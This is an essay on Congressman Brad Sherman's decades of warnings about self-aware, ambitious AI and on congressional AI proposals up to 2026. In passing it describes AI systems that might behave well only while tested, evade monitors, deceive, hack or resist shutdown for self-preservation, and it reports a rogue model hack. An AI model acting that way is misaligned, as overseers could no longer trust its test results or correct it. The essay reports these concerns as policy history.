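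In the keynote, Sherman predicted that machines smarter than humans would arrive gradually, but he also predicted that better computers would help build still better ones. He did not try to reconcile these predictions, which are in tension. If the feedback is strong, progress could be slow for decades and then very fast, and most of the warning time would pass while the machines still seemed harmless.

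### The treaty hearing of 2008

By 2008 Sherman had left the Science Committee, and he said he had thought this meant he could no longer talk about engineered intelligence in committee. He said he was waiting for a foreign policy scholar to make the subject relevant to the nonproliferation subcommittee he now chaired. Jamie Metzl, executive vice president of the Asia Society, did so with "Brave New World War", an article on genetic engineering in the journal *Democracy*. Democracy (2008) announced that the article had led to a hearing, which took place on 19 June. The hearing's full title included the question of whether the world would get "sensible international regulation or a new kind of arms race". Sherman noted that supercomputers were just outside the hearing's scope.

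Metzl proposed to borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. In his version, countries advanced in genetics would share basic science with those that accepted common rules on altering human genes. Experts would report each year on what every country was doing, and a country that allowed violations could lose some of the benefits. Metzl argued that countries that disliked genetic enhancement had worse alternatives: they could do nothing and fall behind, join the race, or try to coerce the others.

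Richard Hayes, who directed the Center for Genetics and Society, thought much of the necessary agreement already existed. He said that 83 per cent of the 30 mostly wealthy countries in the OECD had banned genetic changes that children would inherit, and 97 per cent had banned reproductive cloning. However, most countries in the world had no policy. Nigel Cameron, president of the Institute on Biotechnology and the Human Future, was less hopeful. He expected political pressure to allow inherited changes as a way of preventing serious disease, because they would be less controversial than screening embryos.

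Sherman wanted the limit to fall on intelligence, which he called "the one area that we do need a treaty on". He would have drawn the line at making an animal more intelligent than others of its kind or enhancing a person above the human average. He asked how a treaty on biology could keep countries well back from that line. A country can stay within the nuclear treaty, at least on some readings, while it learns to make bomb fuel, and then leave the treaty when it is a few months short of a weapon. The government does not let people get within eight inches of the gold at Fort Knox, he said, and then trust the law to stop them from grabbing a bar.

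Metzl answered that it probably couldn't. He would regulate what people did with the science and leave most of the research alone, because "knowledge finds a way". Sherman said this scared him a little. Hayes called the question one of the most critical and said he had no answer.

The exchange exposed the main weakness of the nuclear comparison. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, which is hard to make and has few uses, but research that might raise intelligence looks much like research on disease, and its main product is knowledge. Sherman came close to saying this when he thanked God for a universe in which a nuclear weapon is much harder to build than a steam engine. He also saw that the nuclear treaty works partly by treating countries unequally, since it allows five to keep their weapons. A treaty on biology might have to allow or ban each technique for everyone.

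Ed Royce of California, the subcommittee's senior Republican, expected agreement to be harder to reach than it had been on nuclear weapons, and said that enforcement might be impossible. Paul Billings, a physician and geneticist who ran a diagnostics company, said that a country that invented a new gun was probably a bigger threat to American lives than one doing biological research that was unlikely to work. Sherman replied that he would not give the hearing's subjects even 1 per cent of the money or attention that went to weapons. But he also told the witnesses that the most likely outcome of these technologies was that humans, as we now understand the word, would not be the dominant species by the end of the century.

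Metzl thought it was too early to draft a treaty. He suggested that the committee first call for a commission on the security implications of genetics. Sherman had made a similar proposal to the House eight years before, for a commission on engineered intelligence.

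## How unusual the warnings were, and what followed

In the spring of 2003, more than twenty members of the House spoke or put statements in the record about the future of nanotechnology. The bill before them already had a clause on nonhuman intelligence. Several members worried about where the technology might lead, but unlike Sherman, they did not worry about machines that could outthink people.

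### What other members feared

In the floor debate on the House Committee on Science's bill, Mike Honda predicted new "social, ethical, philosophical and legal issues". He expected disputes like those over genetic screening, privacy and intellectual property, which he thought people could have prepared for earlier. Chris Bell reminded the House of DDT and asbestos, and cited an early study in which carbon nanotubes scarred the lungs of mice and rats. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who proposed the panels of ordinary citizens, wanted to avoid a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food.

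Brad Miller, a North Carolina Democrat, came closer to Sherman's sense of scale. He compared self-replicating particles to kudzu, a Japanese vine that Americans had planted to control erosion and that by then covered seven million acres of the South. But he was worried about self-replication, not machine intelligence. He did not want research on ethics left to philosophers and theologians "wondering if we are playing God".

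Bell had co-sponsored two of Sherman's amendments and agreed with him on funding the research, but they did not agree on what it should study. Bell was uneasy about Sherman's subject. At the House Committee on Science hearing in April, he said that talk of a "post-species" was going to "scare a lot of people", and that debates about ethics in science sometimes seemed to rest on misinformation.

Other members speculated too. Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, told the House that the average American might live to 120 within 30 years, partly thanks to "small rockets in one's bloodstream". This was about as bold as anything Sherman said and looked about as far ahead. Sherman stood out because his forecast might be bad news, while most speakers in the debate were promoting a spending bill.

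Sherman was not the only person in Congress to bring up runaway machine intelligence. In 2007 the Joint Economic Committee published *Nanotechnology: The Future Is Coming Sooner Than You Think*, a study issued under Jim Saxton, a New Jersey Republican. It discussed the "singularity", a period some forecasters expected after 2020, in which intelligent machines would speed up science and make discoveries too complex for people. The study is poor evidence that Saxton shared Sherman's fear, because it presented the singularity as a possible stage of technological progress and because a committee study commits its sponsor to much less than a speech does.

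Other members of Congress may have shared Sherman's concern. Congress held thousands of hearings and debates between 2000 and 2010, and a search of the printed record finds only the terms searched for. A search for "superintelligence" could easily miss Sherman himself, who used his own term. The record also leaves out private conversations, and a member who said nothing may have dismissed the idea or never heard of it. One similar speech would prove that Sherman wasn't alone, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence that he was.

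### Amusement more than opposition

Ralph Hall told the House in May 2003 that some concerns about nanotechnology "seem more in the realm of science fiction". He contrasted them with "very real issues" about the effects of tiny particles on health and the environment. He did not name Sherman, and he could have meant the robot swarms in Crichton's novel just as easily as Sherman's warnings. Shortly afterwards he introduced Sherman as "a very valuable member of our committee". Still, Hall put toxicity first, and Sherman's subject would have ranked low among his concerns.

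Dana Rohrabacher's complaint about social scientists at the April hearing is even weaker evidence of opposition. He called himself the "skunk at the lawn party", but he spoke before Sherman did, and his complaint was not about thinking machines.

The committee treated Sherman with good humour. He told the witnesses he had hours of material but only five minutes, and invited them to lunch. Boehlert announced the offer to the whole room. This was friendlier than the reaction Sherman's staff had predicted in 2000, but it meant that nobody on the committee had to say whether his argument was wrong.

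Wonkette didn't address the argument either. Its post about his 2006 request, headlined "Protecting Your Family From the Robot Menace", joked that if Sherman wanted robots without self-awareness, ambition or intelligence, he should get them elected to Congress. This slightly misstated the request, since Sherman had not asked anyone to keep machines unintelligent.

### A tenth of the research money

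Sherman reused the 2007 keynote in a statement to the House Science Committee in 2019. On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he gave the House a longer and partly new version.

Two days earlier Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker, had brought members together to hear about AI from two MIT professors. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had recently asked for a six-month pause in AI research. Sherman thought a pause would not happen and would achieve little if it did. He said China would not stop and American companies saw big profits. He also said Congress had already "squandered at least 23 years".

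Instead, he proposed spending 10 per cent of "all the money we spend on AI research" on preventing and monitoring for self-awareness, volition and ambition in machines. The reserve he had failed to win in 2003 was half that share and would have covered every social and ethical question, including toxicity. He did not say whether "we" meant the government or the whole country. A tenth of federal AI research spending would be an ordinary budget item. If the country was spending trillions of dollars on AI, as he said in 2026, a tenth would be hundreds of billions.

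In an afterthought that was the best new idea in the speech, Sherman said researchers should perhaps also monitor whether an AI knows that they are monitoring it. A system that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards, so a good result would mean little unless researchers could rule this out.

Sherman still gave much of his time to biology. He thought CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, might matter more than ChatGPT. He wanted rules that would let engineers prevent intellectual disability but not raise anyone's intelligence above the human average. He also imagined dictators such as Kim Jong-un breeding submissive people. In 2007 he had described a giant mammal weighing 2,000 pounds, with a 300-pound brain. He now described one weighing 1,000 pounds, with a 100-pound brain, and by 2026 he had reduced the brain to 90 pounds. He never explained these figures,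 and they are best read as illustrations.

He then turned to Pakistan and Ethiopia. The only other member to speak in his half-hour was Jodey Arrington, who congratulated Texas Tech University on its 100th anniversary.

### The small box on top of the big box

In June 2026 Sherman told graduates at the University of California, Los Angeles that he had recently introduced "the most important legislation that I'll ever introduce". According to the text published by his office, the bill would fund research on a "small box on top of the big box". The big box is an AI system, and the small one would monitor it for self-awareness, ambition, a survival instinct and self-direction, and prevent these traits.

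*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a summary from Brad Sherman's office, describes a programme of research and grants at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The programme would develop methods of monitoring AI systems and of preventing them from setting their own goals. The summary lists no bill number or cosponsors and does not mention any duty on companies to use the methods.

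His office developed the bill with Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sherman had met the institute's staff 23 years earlier, in 2003, when it was called the Singularity Institute.

The funding request had become much smaller. Brad Sherman's office suggests "a few million" dollars, against trillions spent on making AI more powerful. That is at most a few dollars per million, whereas the 2023 proposal would have set aside $100,000 per million. A small programme is easier to pass and could pay for useful tests, but it could not match what AI companies spend on the systems it would have to monitor.

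The summary's claim that "virtually nothing" is being done about truly catastrophic risks is an exaggeration. The summary itself cites research in *Nature* on models capable of deception and even of plotting murder to reach a goal, and scientists who run such tests are working on the danger Sherman describes. He has a stronger case that they have far too little money, and that companies have weak reasons to pay for work that might delay a product.

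A monitor also has to be hard to fool, especially if the machine it monitors is much more capable than it is. Researchers would need to know how to recognize ambition in a machine.

Four days after the UCLA speech, Sherman drafted two amendments to a bill of more than a thousand pages. The bill was before the House Rules Committee, which decides what amendments members may offer on the floor. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) asked Congress to declare that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to control self-awareness and ambition in AI. Such a declaration, called a "sense of Congress", states an opinion and is not legally binding.

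Sherman's second *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) went further. It would have widened a definition in the bill to cover AI that may show "indicator properties" of self-awareness or ambition. For self-awareness, he listed the capacity to keep and use an internal model of oneself over time. For ambition, he listed misalignment, hacking, self-improvement, and deception in pursuit of uncontrollable goals. Another item covered avoiding shutdown and "self-preservation as an instrumental strategy".

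That last phrase marks a change in his thinking. In 2007 he had treated the will to survive as something a machine either has or lacks. The amendment would also cover Omohundro's kind of machine, which protects itself only as a means to some other goal. The list is also much easier to test than "ambition", the word he had taken to DARPA. But it is too broad, because an obedient tool can hack on its owner's orders, and the words "may possess" could cover almost any advanced system.

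At UCLA, Sherman urged graduates to work with all nations so that "the power of intelligence remains a human monopoly", and he again suggested the nuclear treaty as a model. This was stricter than either the bill or the amendments. A human monopoly would rule out a superhuman machine even if it had no ambition, while his bill would leave companies free to build one.

### Dates that stayed a generation away

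Sherman's forecasts for machines look less consistent side by side than his warnings do.

| Occasion | What he expected | Date implied | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 hearing, as he later summed it up | A computer that exceeds human intelligence and passes the Turing test | About 2028 | 25 |
| 2005 UCLA address | A self-aware computer far more intelligent than people | About 2035 | 30 |
| 2006 markup | A supercomputer that exceeds human intelligence | About 2031 | 25 |
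| 2023 floor speech | AI that is truly intelligent and perhaps self-aware and ambitious | After 2050 | At least 27 |

Each forecast put the event at least 25 years away, even though 20 years passed between the first and the last. The date moved partly because Sherman was not always predicting the same thing, since only some of the forecasts mentioned self-awareness. But he also changed his standard in 2023. He said that ChatGPT had clearly passed the Turing test, five years before the date he had forecast in 2003, but that the test was no longer valid. He argued that a program with internet access could copy human replies without understanding them, like a parrot, so real intelligence was probably still decades away.

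He had a point about the test, but the parrot comparison has not held up. By late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so they had no existing proofs to copy. AI also wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

The forecast for 2028 has held up best. Machines already do some of the hardest intellectual work better than nearly everyone. If exceeding human intelligence means being better at everything, the question is still open, with about two years to go. The 2035 forecast may never be clearly settled, because scientists have no agreed test for self-awareness in a machine. The 2023 forecast already looks much too late, at least for intelligence.

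Sherman seems to have dropped it. His office's summary of the 2026 bill cites predictions by OpenAI head Sam Altman and others that AI will surpass human intelligence "within a few years". At UCLA he read his 2005 forecast aloud and joked that he was obviously a prophet. He did not mention that three years earlier he had told the House the issue would not affect anyone until the second half of the century.

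### Congress in 2026

By 2026, members of both parties were talking about human extinction or loss of control without apology. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), published by Dave Min's office, describes a House Oversight subcommittee's discussion in April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits in time.

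Members at that meeting also raised fake pornography, government data and energy use, so superhuman AI was now one of many worries. But it no longer had to be raised under a label like nanotechnology. In September, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote of "science fiction come to life" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He used the phrase as a reason to act, whereas Hall had used "science fiction" to separate some concerns from the real ones.

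Events had helped to change the tone. In July, after a rogue model carried out a hack, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is close to Sherman's. Whitesides's office says that under it a centre at NIST would track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. That is easier to measure than self-awareness, and it is the feedback loop Sherman described in 2007.

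The most sweeping proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It went further than Sherman's request in 2000, which was only for a commission. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

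Lawmakers who agree on the danger have not agreed on a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Cappelletti considered the Sanders and Casar bill unlikely to pass, and it had not become law by December.

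Their bill also shows how hard it is to write Sherman's concern into law. It defines superintelligence partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, so a court would have to decide whether that means ability at one task, most tasks or all of them. Sherman left the same question open in 2003 when he asked the witnesses for a number.
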